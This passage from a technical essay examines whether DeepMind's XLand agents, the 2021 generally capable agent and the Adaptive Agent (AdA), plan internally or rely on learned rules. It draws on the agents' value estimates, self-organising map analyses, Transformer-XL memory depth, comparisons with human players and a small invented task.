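At first, the value of the whole goal is closest to that of the orange-floor option. The agent grabs the pyramid and looks for a way to the floor. About 2.5 seconds into the episode, it sees the yellow sphere. The value of the yellow-sphere option rises sharply, and the value of the whole goal now follows it instead. The agent gives up on the floor, carries the pyramid to the sphere and keeps both in view.

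Stooke and colleagues write that the episode hints at "intentional decisions about which options to satisfy". The episode shows that the network's estimates respond quickly to new information and that the agent changes course at about the same time. A planner could behave like this if it predicted a short walk to the sphere and a longer one to the floor. But the estimates would also change this way if the network had simply learned that an option is worth more when its objects are visible and nearby. Its varied training gave it plenty of opportunity to learn which sights usually precede reward.

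A scene with the sphere close but just beyond a wall, with a long detour around it, would have been more informative. A network that used only distance would still raise the option's value, while one that computed the route would raise it less. Even a smaller increase could have another explanation, because the network might have learned to associate walls with lower value.

### Values that agree with one another

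Adding an option to a goal can't make the goal worth less to a perfect player, who is free to ignore the new option. If $V^*(g)$ is the best achievable value of a goal $g$ and $g_i$ is the goal that consists of option $i$ alone, then

$$V^*(g) \geq \max_i V^*(g_i)$$

Stooke and colleagues call this value consistency, and they trained the network to satisfy it. If an option has a higher value than the whole goal, and the estimates are right, the agent would do better to act as if that option were its only goal. Training therefore moves the whole goal's value and vector towards those of the blend, in which the better option has the most weight.

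The finished agent's estimates were consistent about 90% of the time on goals with more than one option. This suggests that the extra training worked, but it doesn't measure foresight or even accuracy, because a network that gave every goal and every option the same value would always be consistent.

When the values are consistent, which is about 90% of the time, the whole goal's vector gets at least as much weight as any option's vector, so no single option can supply more than half of the blend. The module can therefore switch fully to an option only in the remaining 10% or so of the time. Stooke and colleagues present the yellow-sphere episode as a clear example of consistent values, so the agent may have turned towards the sphere mainly because the whole goal's vector changed. We don't know what the network computed to change it.

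One could test this by holding the yellow-sphere option's value at its earlier, low level while the sphere comes into view. If the agent turned towards the sphere anyway, it didn't need the module's comparison of options to do so. Stooke and colleagues report no such experiment.

### Arranging the network's activity on a map

To find out what else the agent's network represents, the team used Kohonen networks (self-organising maps), which arrange complicated data on a flat surface. Each data point is the list of numbers that one part of the agent's network produced at one moment. The map is a disc of 900 cells, each with a prototype, which is a list of the same length.

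For each data point, the method finds the cell with the most similar prototype and moves that prototype a little closer to the data point. It also moves the prototypes of nearby cells, but by less. After 5,000 rounds, similar patterns of activity belong to the same cell or to neighbouring ones.

Stooke and colleagues separately mapped the LSTM's output, the goal embedding (the part of the network that turns the goal into numbers) and GOAT's output. The main text gives the number of episodes gathered for this as 30,000, while the appendix gives 3,000, with 60 moments taken from each, for a total of 180,000 moments. The appendix's figures are consistent with each other and average 200 moments per cell.

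Only after making the maps did the team bring in facts about the game, such as whether the agent was holding an object. For each cell, they calculated the share of its moments at which the fact was true. If the share reached a certain threshold, they guessed "true" for every moment in the cell, and otherwise "false". They scored these guesses by their balanced accuracy:

$$\text{BAC} = \max_T \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right]$$

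The first fraction is the share of true cases guessed correctly, and the second is the share of false cases guessed correctly. $T$ is the threshold, which the team set to whatever value gave the best score. Weighting the two shares equally matters when a fact is rarely true. If the agent held an object at only 10% of moments, always guessing "false" would be right 90% of the time but would have a balanced accuracy of 0.5, the same as a coin toss.

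Stooke and colleagues count a fact as represented if predictions of it have a balanced accuracy of at least 0.8. Predictions that were right for 75% of the true cases and 85% of the false ones would just pass.

Researchers more often use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read one fact from a network's activity. A Kohonen network forms its map without any information about the facts, so it reveals a fact only if that fact makes a large enough difference to the overall pattern of activity. The agent's network may still contain facts that don't show up on the map.

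### What the maps revealed

| Fact | Result |
|---|---|
| The episode is in roughly its first half | Present in the LSTM and GOAT outputs, absent from the goal embedding |
| The agent is holding an object | Present in the LSTM and GOAT outputs, absent from the goal embedding |
| The agent is in a rewarding state | Clearly represented |
| The agent is in a rewarding state and the network's predictions about the active option are all correct | Clearly represented |
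| The agent is one predicate short of reward, or several | Clear in the goal embedding, less distinct in GOAT's output |
| The goal has one option, or several | Clear in the goal embedding, absent from GOAT's output |
| The network's predictions about all the predicates in the goal are correct | Absent from all three |

In its announcement, quoted in *From DeepMind's blog, Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), DeepMind credits the agents with some awareness of their own bodies and of time passing, and with a grasp of how their games are built overall. The evidence about the body concerns whether the agent is holding something. The network receives this information as an input at every step, so the map shows only that it is still present in GOAT's output. The evidence about time is slightly stronger, because the agent has no clock among its inputs and its memory must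 somehow keep track.

The most interesting result is that the network recognises the rewarding state without receiving the reward, even in worlds and games it never trained on. The designers helped it do this by training it to predict predicates and by training GOAT's value estimates to match those of the separate value component that does receive the reward. A planner and a rule-follower would both need to recognise success, so this result doesn't favour either explanation.

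Of the quantities in the table, the number of missing predicates comes closest to measuring how much the agent still has to do. It can be partly inferred from the goal, since an option with only one predicate can never be more than one short. On the map of GOAT's output, moments with one missing predicate and moments with several lie in similar regions. Stooke and colleagues suggest that the difference may matter less by the time the network chooses an action. A plan would have to include more than this count, such as which predicate to change first and how.

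From the last row of the table, they conclude that the agent has a "very good, but focused, understanding" of the world and attends mainly to the option it is pursuing. That may be true, but their test doesn't show it. They looked for a sign that all of the network's predictions were correct, and a network can predict every predicate without containing such a sign. The yellow-sphere episode even suggests the opposite, because seeing the sphere raised the value of an option the agent wasn't pursuing at the time.

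Stooke and colleagues also looked for single cells that each indicated a particular fact. They found one each for being early in the episode, expecting high reward, being in a rewarding state and being several predicates short, all with a balanced accuracy above 75%. They then used these cells to interpret the agent's internal state in the case studies. Ten seconds into the pyramid episode, the pattern on the map closely resembles the pattern at the end of the yellow-sphere episode, and the researchers describe both as a "content" state. This pattern came after the slab had landed, as did the jump in the agent's value estimate, so it isn't a sign of foresight.

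### Why a new goal did so little harm

The goal-free memory helps explain why the agent performed so well when its goal changed partway through an episode. The LSTM never received the old goal, so it has no record of that goal to erase, and GOAT can read the same memory using the new goal. Stooke and colleagues write that this layout is "arguably" responsible for the agent's ability to react to a new goal without being trained to do so.

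The agent did about as well when the team wiped its memory, which is harder to explain. The information the LSTM stored in the first minute should have been about as useful for the new goal as for the old one, and the co-players stood still throughout the test, so they did not make it out of date.

One possible reason is the length of the test. The extended episodes ran to 1,350 steps, 450 more than any in training. Because the network keeps track of time, running past the training length may have hurt the play of the agent with its memory intact enough to hide the benefit of a map.

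### No search for future actions

Stooke and colleagues looked for facts about the goal, the present situation, the time elapsed and the reward to come, but not about what the agent is going to do. Their analysis therefore does not test the first condition for planning, that the agent forms a sequence of future actions.

The researchers had the data to look for information about the agent's future actions. A recording of an episode includes what the agent did after each moment, so they could have used the same maps to test facts such as "the agent will pick up the black pyramid within five seconds" or "the agent will take the ramp on the left". Bush and colleagues later looked for this kind of information in their Sokoban agent. Finding it in the 2021 agent wouldn't have been enough to show planning, because a learned rule also makes an agent's next move predictable. But planning would have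 become a more plausible explanation if the network had represented actions many steps ahead, including some that depended on parts of the world the agent had yet to reach.

The option values predict reward, but they don't show that the agent meets the second condition, which requires it to evaluate its plans by predicting their consequences. Each value belongs to an option, such as having the pyramid near the sphere, and not to a particular way of bringing it about. If two routes led to the sphere and one was blocked, GOAT would still produce a single number for the option, and we couldn't tell from that number whether the network had considered either route.

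The third condition requires researchers to change a plan inside the network and see whether the agent's behaviour changes to match. *Searching for Goals*, a blog post about another agent's internal workings, describes an earlier study in which researchers changed a maze-solving agent's behaviour by altering its network's representation of a feature. Stooke and colleagues don't report altering any activity in the 2021 agent. We know from its design that the option values feed into the choice of action, but not how much the agent's behaviour depends on them. We know even less about how much it depends on the facts on the maps, because a fact can be easy to read from a network that doesn't use it.

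## How was the Adaptive Agent built, and where in it could planning happen?

The physics and the objects behaved the same way in every task the 2021 agent faced, so it did not have to work them out afresh each time. For AdA, DeepMind added *production rules* to XLand to create tasks in which the agent would first have to find something out. Each rule has a condition, such as a yellow sphere being near a black cube, and a list of new objects, which may be empty. When the condition is met, the objects named in it vanish and the new ones appear.

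*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes three ways of hiding these rules from the player. Take a rule that turns a yellow sphere and a black cube into a purple cube when they are near each other:

- If the task hides the whole rule, the agent knows only that a rule exists.
- If it hides the yellow sphere, the agent knows that some object near a black cube will produce a purple cube. The sphere is then masked in all the other rules too.
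- If it hides the relation, the agent knows that the sphere and the cube are involved, but not whether they must be near each other, touch or have a clear line between them.

To make a training task, a program picks a goal at random and adds a chain of one to four rules that the player must trigger to get the objects it needs. The goal is a single predicate, so it has no options to choose between. The program then adds up to ten distractor objects and some dead-end rules, which can use up a necessary object and produce only distractors. An agent that triggers every rule it comes across may therefore make its task unsolvable. The single-agent version of AdA, described here, trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks that combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games.

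### Learning without changing the weights

A trial lasts between 10 and 40 seconds, depending on the task. Then every object goes back to its starting place, and the agent starts again facing a random direction. A training episode consists of one to six trials of the same task. AdA keeps its memory from trial to trial and loses it only when the episode ends. A dead end therefore wastes at most the rest of one trial, and in the next trial AdA can use what it learned from the mistake.

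DeepMind used black-box meta-reinforcement learning, so the agent's method for learning from earlier trials was learned in training, not programmed. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) describes this approach as using a slow learning algorithm to produce a fast one. (It uses the words "trial" and "episode" the other way round.) The slow algorithm is ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to increase the reward over a whole series of attempts at one task, then moves on to another. A fixed sequence of moves would do badly because the tasks keep changing, so training favours weights that use the memory to work out what the current task requires. By the end, the weights contain a learning procedure, and the network's activity records what that procedure has learned so far.

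For example, Duan and colleagues gave an agent several attempts at finding a target in an unfamiliar maze. The best strategy is to explore the maze efficiently on the first attempt and go straight to the target on the next. An agent could do this by searching a map in its memory, or by following a rule that links remembered sights to turns.

*Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), another early paper on the method, points out that the procedure a network learns can differ starkly from the algorithm that trained its weights. We therefore can't use AdA's training algorithm to infer how it learns within an episode.

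Duan and colleagues also tested their agent on simulated slot machines and compared it with the Gittins index, a calculation that accounts for how useful it would be later to know more about each machine. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, the index earned about 464 points and the agent about 439. When they trained the same kind of network to copy the index's choices, it did as well as the index. The network had learned to make the choices of a forward-looking calculation, but we can't tell from its score whether it carries out anything like that calculation.

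### AdA's network and memory

AdA acts 7.5 times a second, on every fourth frame of a simulation that runs at 30 frames per second. At each step, the network combines the current image with the goal, the visible parts of the rules, its previous action and reward, the time left and the number of trials left. It feeds all of this into the memory and computes the policy and value estimate from the memory's output.

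AdA's memory receives both the reward and the goal, whereas the 2021 agent's policy never received the reward and its memory never received the goal. So AdA doesn't have to recognise success by sight, and it can store conclusions about its current goal, such as which object to fetch next.

The memory is a Transformer-XL, a Transformer that keeps its internal states from earlier steps. It has six stacked blocks. Each block uses attention to compare the current state with the stored ones and mix in information from those that seem most relevant. A small feedforward network then processes the result and passes it to the next block.

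Each block can draw on 300 stored states, which cover 40 seconds. Those states may contain information from earlier steps, so with six blocks the memory can in theory reach back 1,800 steps, which is four minutes or six trials of the maximum length.

The single-agent model has 353 million weights, of which 169 million are in the Transformer. It trained for 100 billion steps, more than 400 years of play at normal speed.

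### Choosing tasks and copying a teacher

The training system selects tasks of suitable difficulty, as it did for the 2021 agent. For AdA, it looks for tasks with high *regret*, the gap between the best possible score and the agent's own. Since nobody knows the best possible score for billions of tasks, it uses the error in AdA's value estimates as a substitute:

$$\left|\, r_t + \gamma \hat{v}^{\,t+1}_0 - \hat{v}^{\,t}_0 \,\right|$$

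Here $\hat{v}^{\,t}_0$ is the value estimate at step $t$, and the other symbols mean the same as before. Suppose the estimate is 10 points of future reward, and one step later AdA has received no reward and the estimate has fallen to 4. Ignoring the discount, the error is 6.

The system keeps an archive of the 1,000 tasks with the highest scores on this measure. One time in five, AdA trains on a task from the archive. Otherwise the system tries out a new task, which replaces the lowest-scoring task in the archive if it scores higher. Only errors in the last trial count towards the score, because errors in earlier trials may just reflect exploration. The archive therefore favours tasks on which AdA still makes large errors after it has had a chance to learn about them. Training on these tasks pushes AdA to do better than simple trial and error, but it could do that either by planning or with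 a more sophisticated learned rule.

AdA also learned from a teacher, a smaller agent with 76 million weights that had trained for 25 billion steps. This distillation lasted for the first four billion steps of AdA's training, as in 2021, and was essential for large models. In two-player experiments, a model with 533 million weights did worse than one with 76 million when both trained without a teacher, but clearly better when both had one.

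Neither AdA nor its teacher trained with extra rewards like self reward-play. If AdA has learned a rule for trying out combinations of objects, it must have done so from tasks in which trying combinations led to reward.

### In what sense is AdA model-based?

Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) describe one of AdA's components as a "dynamics model for planning" in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the research that led to AdA. They also write that a model-based agent can base its decisions on the model's predictions. But the published design shows no sign that AdA consults this model before it acts.

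The model is the four-step predictor that Muesli trains, a small LSTM attached to the Transformer's output. During training, it receives the actions that AdA went on to take, and Muesli reduces the errors in its predictions of rewards, values and action probabilities:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_r^t &= \sum_{i=0}^{4} \left(\hat{r}_i^{\,t} - r_{t+i}\right)^2 \\
\mathcal{L}_v^t &= \sum_{i=0}^{4} \left(\hat{v}_i^{\,t} - G_{t+i}\right)^2 \\
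\mathcal{L}_\pi^t &= \sum_{i=0}^{4} \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{CMPO}}^{t+i} \,\|\, \hat{\pi}_i^{\,t}\right)
\end{aligned}
$$

The hats mark predictions, and $i$ is the number of steps ahead being predicted. The first line compares predicted rewards with actual rewards. The second compares predicted values with $G$, an estimate based on the rewards that followed and the model's predictions. In the third line, KL measures how far the predicted action probabilities are from $\pi_{\text{CMPO}}$, an improved version of the current policy.

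To find this improved policy, Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues (2021), in *Muesli*, use the model to look one step ahead. For each action $a$ in a situation $s$, they add the predicted reward to the discounted value of the predicted next situation:

$$\hat{q}(s,a) = \hat{r}_1(s,a) + \gamma \hat{v}_1(s,a)$$

Training raises the probability of actions that look better than average and lowers the probability of those that look worse. A limit prevents any single update from changing the probabilities too much. For example, suppose two actions each have a probability of 50%, and one looks much better than average and the other much worse. With Hessel and colleagues' limit, the new target probabilities would be about 88% and 12%.

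This procedure compares the predicted consequences of different actions, but only during training, so it is a one-step form of background planning. Hessel and colleagues state that their agent "acts directly with a policy network" and uses one-step look-ahead only in its updates. AdA also takes its actions from a policy network. It uses a slightly older copy of the network, called the target network, which doesn't run a search either.

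In one experiment, Hessel and colleagues added search to their Muesli agent. On a 9-by-9 Go board, Muesli without search was weaker than an agent that used Monte Carlo tree search both to learn and to play. When the trained Muesli agent could use tree search during evaluation, it made up part of the difference. In Go, at least, training hadn't given the network an internal substitute good enough to make external search unnecessary. The AdA paper doesn't describe adding search to AdA.

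Even if AdA used its model, four steps would cover only 16 frames, or about 0.53 seconds. That is between 1% and 5% of a trial, and often not enough time to carry an object across a room. The value predicted at the fourth step includes later rewards, but it is a single number that doesn't specify how to earn them.

The model may still have influenced what the Transformer represents. In Muesli, prediction errors also adjust the layers that feed the model, so those layers learn to supply information useful for predicting rewards and values. Hessel and colleagues found that Atari scores fell when they trained the model to predict only one step ahead, even though the policy updates use only one-step predictions. AdA's training therefore encourages at least a short-range world model.

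It also encourages the Transformer to represent what AdA is about to do, because the model has to predict AdA's action probabilities. Finding AdA's actions for the next half-second in the Transformer's output therefore wouldn't be good evidence of a plan. Researchers would need to find actions further ahead than the model's training requires.

### Where could a learned search fit?

AdA's design limits how a learned search could work. The limits below are inferred from the architecture, so they don't establish what AdA computes.

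A search needs some calculations to happen one after another. To look two moves ahead, a program must predict the result of the first move before it can predict the result of the second. We can therefore ask how many calculations in a row each kind of memory allows.

*Efficient Transformers* (2020), a survey, gives the equations for Transformer-XL, in which each block reads the current and stored states of the layer below. In simplified form:

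$$h_t^{n} = f_n\left(h_t^{n-1},\, h_{t-1}^{n-1},\, \ldots,\, h_{t-300}^{n-1}\right)$$

Here $h_t^n$ is the output of block $n$ at step $t$. Information can stay in memory between blocks, but it moves up one level each time a block uses it, and after the sixth block it goes to the parts of the network that choose the action. An observation of any age can therefore pass through at most six blocks on its way to an action. This holds for every size of AdA the team trained, because they enlarged the model by widening the six blocks rather than adding more.

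An LSTM instead feeds its own output back into itself:

$$h_t = f\left(h_{t-1},\, x_t\right)$$

where $x_t$ is the new input. Each update can build on the result of the last one, so a 300-step trial allows a chain of 300 updates. The 2021 agent's 900-step episodes allowed 900. If an agent with an LSTM stood still for ten seconds, it would gain 75 more updates in which to continue a calculation. AdA would gain 75 more stored states, but its chain would still be six blocks long.

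These counts measure computing power only approximately, because a Transformer block contains several operations and AdA has further layers before and after the memory. But those layers add only a fixed number of operations, while the LSTM's chain grows with time.

*Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (Fan, Lavril and colleagues, 2020) identified the same restriction in Transformers generally and introduced a version whose lowest layer can read the highest-level results of earlier steps. Small, shallow models of this kind did much better than comparable ordinary Transformers on tasks that included reinforcement learning, so the restriction can matter in practice.

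Six blocks could still be enough for a short search. AdA might represent several possible futures side by side in one pass and use successive blocks to extend and compare them. If it needed one block to predict the effect of each production rule and one more to compare the results, it could look five rules ahead, and the chains in its training tasks have at most four. Individual movements would be much harder to plan this way, because a ten-second walk takes 75 actions. AdA would have to plan in larger units, such as "go to the ramp" or "bring the sphere to the cube".

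AdA could also spread a search over time. It might use its lower blocks to evaluate one possible future at each of several steps, store the results and compare them later in its higher blocks. This would let it evaluate more futures, but not follow each one further. It also couldn't repeatedly extend the most promising future, as Monte Carlo tree search does, because the results of comparisons in the higher blocks never get back to the lower ones.

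Results from the upper blocks can get back to the lower blocks only through AdA's behaviour. The network receives its previous action as an input, along with an image of the world after that action. If AdA chooses an object and turns towards it, the next image will show the object in front of it, and the lower blocks can continue from there. But an action carries far less information than the network's internal state. And if AdA has to try a combination to find out what it does, it is experimenting rather than predicting the result.

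The 2021 XLand agent's memory allows long chains of calculation but doesn't receive the goal. AdA's memory does receive it, but allows only short chains. The Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied has an advantage over both because it repeats its internal computation several times before each move.

DeepMind trained three agents of the same total size with different memories, and comparing them gives some indication of whether longer chains would have helped AdA. The agent with a GRU, a recurrent network similar to an LSTM, failed to adapt over repeated trials. A GRU allows long chains but has no separate store of past states to consult. The agent that combined a GRU with attention over stored states came close to the one with a Transformer-XL, which did best.

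The agent that combined the two had both a long chain and access to its past, but it didn't beat the six-block Transformer. This suggests that looking up past experience mattered more in XLand 2.0 than calculating for a long time. The result is only weak evidence against long internal searches, because a network with room for one may still fail to learn it. The combined agent also stored less of its past, keeping only every eighth state and at most 64 of them, which may have held it back for reasons unrelated to planning.

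## How did the Adaptive Agent discover hidden rules and improve with practice?

DeepMind released *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* in January 2023 and presented a revised version that July at ICML, a machine learning conference. The paper illustrates AdA's learning with a hand-authored task, Wrong Pair Disappears. The player's goal is to hold a black cube, but none exists at the start. Two production rules, both hidden from the player, apply to the objects that are there. One creates the cube, and the other destroys objects needed to make it. The layout makes the task harder because some drops are one-way and walls and floors block much of the view.

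The conference version of the paper opens with one episode of this task, in which each trial lasts 20 seconds. In the first trial AdA reaches a dead end and earns nothing. In the second it makes the cube and earns 13 points. In the third it does so more efficiently and earns 16.

AdA's results vary a lot between episodes, because it starts each trial facing a random direction and chooses its actions partly by chance. The team therefore ran every task 50 times for each number of trials and averaged the results. In Wrong Pair Disappears, AdA's average reward rose with the number of trials. When given eight trials, it earned almost as much reward in the last one as a copy of AdA that had trained further on the hand-authored tasks.

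An agent can't plan which pair to try first, because it can't predict the effect of a rule it doesn't know. Planning could help from the second trial onwards, when the agent remembers what happened to the first pair. But it would also work if the agent had simply learned to try another combination when one destroyed objects without producing the one in the goal, and to repeat a combination that led to reward. The improvement from 13 to 16 points is just as ambiguous, because AdA may have planned a shorter route or gone straight to objects it remembered as useful.

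### A thousand unfamiliar tasks

The team also tested AdA on 1,000 tasks from the program that generated its training tasks. The worlds and the combinations of goal and production rules were new, but the objects and types of rule were familiar. A score of 1 means AdA's reward in the last trial matched the best last-trial reward of a copy fine-tuned on the test tasks.

| Measure on the 1,000 test tasks | With one trial | With 13 trials |
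|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks with a score above 0.8 | 40% | 72% |
| 20th percentile of scores | 0.04 | 0.61 |

With a single trial, AdA earned some reward on 88% of the tasks. Extra trials raised its score on over 80% of them, and the second trial helped most. An agent trained only on single-trial episodes did about as well as AdA on the first trial, so AdA's advantage came from how it used its memory of earlier trials.

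The four hand-authored "Same signature" tasks show why memory matters. They have the same world, objects and goal, and each has three hidden rules, so they look identical to AdA on the first step. In one, the player must bring together two objects of matching colour. Another requires all three rules, and in a third, two of the rules are dead ends. No fixed sequence of moves would do well in all four, so an agent has to base its later actions on what it has found out. Both a planner and a learned rule that depends on memory can do this.

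### AdA and human players

To find out whether AdA learns as quickly as people, the Adaptive Agents Team recruited 100 players for the 30 single-player hand-authored tasks. Each player first practised on 23 other tasks. Because people remember what they learned in earlier episodes, each player attempted each test task in only one episode, which had one, two, three, five or eight trials. The players saw the world at 800 by 600 pixels, while AdA saw it at 96 by 72. Before each trial, players could take as long as they liked to read the goal and any visible rules.

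The median scores of both AdA and the players rose with the number of trials. The players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the team drew a second graph with each group's scores divided by that group's maximum. In the conference version, the team also subtracted each group's minimum first. After this scaling, AdA's curve lies above the players', and the team concludes that AdA improves at least as quickly as people do.

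This rescaling removes differences in how well people and AdA played. To use made-up numbers, if people improved from 0.2 to 0.4 and AdA from 0.5 to 0.9, both would go from 0 to 1 after rescaling. "Human-timescale" therefore describes how many trials the improvement takes. We can't infer from it whether AdA learns the way people do, because different methods can produce the same curve.

The hand-authored tasks were also not a completely independent test. AdA didn't train on them, but the team chose its best agent's training settings by how well agents adapted to these tasks. The 1,000 generated tasks are better evidence of how widely AdA adapts.

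People and AdA found different tasks hard. In "Small Workstation, All Rules Visible", the player has to combine eight objects on a high plateau by triggering five rules, some of them more than once. AdA could solve this task and people couldn't, probably because it requires precise control. Since the rules are visible, an agent could work out the whole sequence before acting, but it could also proceed one step at a time by looking for a visible rule whose required objects are available. Tasks with visible rules are more useful for studying planning than tasks with hidden ones, because the agent has the information it needs to predict the results of its actions. The team's discussion doesn't compare AdA's first attempts at the visible and hidden versions of the same task.

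### Two players with one goal

The team trained a separate agent on an equal mix of single-player tasks and two-player tasks in which both players shared a goal. This agent improved with more trials on almost 90% of its test tasks. In the hand-authored task "Pass Over the Wall Repeatedly", an opaque wall separates the players, who must pass three objects over it in a particular order. With few trials, two copies of the agent sometimes worked together and sometimes separately. With more trials, they took shorter paths and divided the work.

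On 216 test tasks that one player could solve alone, two copies of the agent scored much higher than one copy with a partner that acted at random. The team takes this as a sign that the copies divide the labour. But the random partner may have lowered the score by getting in the way or using up a necessary object, so a partner that stood still would have made a fairer comparison. Good teamwork also doesn't require either copy to predict the other's actions. The agent had trained with earlier versions of itself, and the two copies may have learned habits that fit together.

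### Longer practice and longer memory

AdA's training episodes had at most six trials. AdA kept improving in episodes of up to 13 trials, but no further. The team then trained smaller agents, with 76 million weights and a memory four times as long, on episodes of up to 24 trials. These agents kept improving in episodes that lasted more than half an hour.

The team also tested each change separately. Training on more trials helped considerably even with the original memory, but a longer memory made no difference without the extra trials. The agents therefore had to learn how to use a longer history. This suggests that AdA's way of learning within an episode is suited to the episodes it trained on, as we would expect of a learned rule.

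A planner might stall too, because its model of the world and its value estimates would come from the same training. AdA also receives the time left until the last trial as an input. This was never more than 200 seconds in training, but it would be 760 at the start of an episode with twenty 40-second trials. An input so far outside the training range could disrupt an agent whether or not it plans.

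The agents that trained on more trials did even better with the longer memory. The team concludes from this that AdA can combine knowledge from many trials and isn't just following a simple strategy based on the previous one. The result counts against a rule such as "repeat the last trial with a small change", but a more complicated rule could use all the earlier trials.

Direct access to that record appears to matter a great deal. An episode of five trials has at most 1,500 steps, so AdA's usual memory of 1,800 steps should in theory be enough. But AdA's scores in such episodes kept rising when the team extended the memory to 4,200 steps. The team infers that it is easier for AdA to consult earlier states directly than to rely on what later states have retained of them. This fits with the plain recurrent network's failure to adapt. A planner and an agent that repeats whatever worked would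 both need to remember what they had learned about the rules, so these results don't distinguish between them.

### Learning from a demonstration

In another experiment, a copy of AdA fine-tuned on the hand-authored tasks controlled AdA's body for the first trial. AdA received its usual observations throughout and chose its own actions from the second trial onward. Although it had never trained on expert demonstrations, its median score was higher with the demonstration than without it for every number of trials. It did not perform as well as the demonstrator.

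AdA receives its previous action and reward as inputs, so a demonstration probably resembles an unusually successful first trial of its own. To learn from a demonstration, AdA may need only the ability it uses to build on its own successes.

Demonstrations helped AdA with short walks to a hidden object but not with long, winding ones, probably because the longer demonstrations didn't fit entirely in its memory. When the solution involved one or two production rules, AdA usually triggered the right ones immediately. With three or more, it tended to remember only some of them and went back to exploring. In the Small Workstation tasks, AdA knocked objects out of place and ended up in situations that the demonstration hadn't included.

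An agent that had worked out the hidden rules from the demonstration and could plan with them should cope better with a misplaced object, because the rules would still be the same. AdA's difficulties look more like those of an agent repeating remembered steps. This is only weak evidence that AdA follows a learned rule rather than planning, because AdA may have failed to store all the hidden rules, and any agent may find it hard to recover an object that falls off the plateau.

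### Spacer Tool

In the task "Spacer Tool", two objects have to end up close together, but each is destroyed if the player lifts or touches it. The solution is to push them together with a third object. Human players could solve this, but AdA couldn't. The Adaptive Agents Team explains that players in XLand very rarely have to use one object to move another.

AdA still failed after the team gave it a demonstration by a human expert, and so did the copy that had trained further on the hand-authored tasks. The difficulty therefore can't only be thinking far enough ahead to come up with the idea of a tool. AdA may have been unable to push one object accurately with another, or to recognise what the demonstrator was doing.

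A human demonstration didn't help with "Transform to Transport" either, where the player has to turn a fragile object into one it can carry, move it, and turn it back. The team suggests that both tasks may be too different from those AdA trained on. This would explain the failures whether AdA was following learned rules and had never learned a suitable one, or was planning with a model that didn't cover such situations.

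### How well does "hypothesis-driven exploration" fit?

The team uses this phrase for AdA's early trials, when it tries different combinations of objects and comes across either the solution or a dead end. The team measured reward and based this description on its own reading of AdA's paths and videos. According to the project's website, the full-length videos show "common behavioural patterns", and viewers shouldn't take them as representative of every episode.

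To test the phrase, we would need to know how often AdA repeats a combination that has already failed, and whether it prefers combinations that would reveal more about the rules. The team reports neither. It also doesn't compare AdA with a simple program that tries each new combination in turn and repeats whatever works. Researchers had made a similar comparison in Alchemy, an earlier set of tasks that inspired the production rules, and found that their trained agent did only slightly better than a random heuristic.

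Later researchers have also relied on rising scores. *XLand-100B* (2024), which presents a large dataset for training agents to learn in context, counts an agent as able to do this when its average reward rises over repeated episodes and then levels off. That is a reasonable test of whether an agent learns, but it doesn't show how. Hoppmann and Scholz see a similar problem in research on large agents generally, arguing that without precise definitions and measures it is hard to tell whether such an agent's abilities amount to genuine meta-learning.

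To test more directly how AdA explores, the team compared its first-trial scores in episodes of one trial and of eight. AdA's inputs include the number of trials left, and a player with eight trials can use the first to gather information, while a player with only one has to go for the reward immediately. The scores were almost identical across the whole test set, so AdA apparently doesn't give up early reward to learn something useful for later.

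This may be the best policy for XLand tasks, as the team points out. But training may also have discouraged AdA from making such sacrifices, because it rewarded success in every trial and discounted later rewards. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) describes a related weakness in RL², the approach that AdA's training follows. Agents trained this way earn little reward on some problems, however long they train. The paper proposes replacing the single policy with two, one to explore and another to exploit what the first finds. AdA's behaviour may likewise reflect the objective it was trained on, since a planner that gave most weight to immediate reward would explore in the same way.

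AdA's behaviour in a navigation task, "Object Permanence: Yellow Cube", is harder to reconcile with hypothesis testing. AdA can see the yellow cube from its starting point but loses sight of it before the path divides. The cube is on the right, but according to the project's website, AdA tends to explore only the left path for several trials and earns nothing. It does better when the layout is the same but the goal is a black cube on the left. The team suspects that training gave AdA a preference for black cubes or for objects on the left. After one expert demonstration of the yellow-cube task, AdA reliably takes the right-hand path.

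An agent that treated "the cube is on the left" as a hypothesis should have dropped it after the first failed trial. A planner that remembered where it had seen the cube would have had a reason to head to the right from the start. In this task, AdA seems to have relied more on a habit from training than on what it had just experienced. But this is only one task, and it has no production rules, so AdA may explore combinations of objects more sensibly than it explores paths.

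Researchers could look inside the network to see whether AdA represents a possible rule before it tries a combination. The January 2023 version of the AdA paper does not analyse AdA's activations, either in the main text or in the appendices on the environment, training settings and individual tasks.

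## Can behaviour tell internal search from learned rules?

AdA explores by trying combinations of objects and returning to one that worked. Either a planner or an agent with a suitable learned rule could do this. A small invented task gives an idea of how well a better test could tell the two apart.

An agent has a cube, a sphere and a pyramid. One of the three possible pairs produces the goal object when the agent brings the two shapes together. Each pair is equally likely to be the right one, and a wrong pair does nothing.

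A planner gives each of the three pairs a one-in-three probability of being right and calculates how many attempts it would need on average starting with each one. If the first pair fails, the planner lowers that pair's probability to zero and raises the other two to one in two. Once it finds the right pair, it predicts that this pair will work again. A second agent remembers only which pairs it has tried and follows a rule, without predicting anything. The rule is to try untried pairs until one works, then repeat that one.

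Each agent is equally likely to succeed on its first, second or third attempt, so both need two attempts on average. In later trials both choose the right pair on the first attempt, so we couldn't tell them apart even after watching them do a thousand tasks.

### Making the task harder

Suppose some objects are further apart, so that the cube and sphere take 5 seconds to try, the cube and pyramid 10, and the sphere and pyramid 30. The planner tries the quickest pair first and the slowest last. It succeeds after 5, 15 or 45 seconds, which is about 22 on average. An agent that picks untried pairs at random takes 30 seconds on average. But an agent that follows the rule "try the quickest untried pair" takes the same time as the planner.

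Now suppose the agent knows that a wrong pair containing the cube destroys both objects. Starting with the quickest pair is now a bad choice, because if it fails, only the pyramid is left. A planner that cares only about success in this trial first tries the sphere and pyramid, which is safe, and then tries one of the pairs with the cube. It succeeds two times in three, while an agent that starts with the quickest pair succeeds one time in three. Adding "try harmless pairs before destructive ones" to the rule would remove this difference too.

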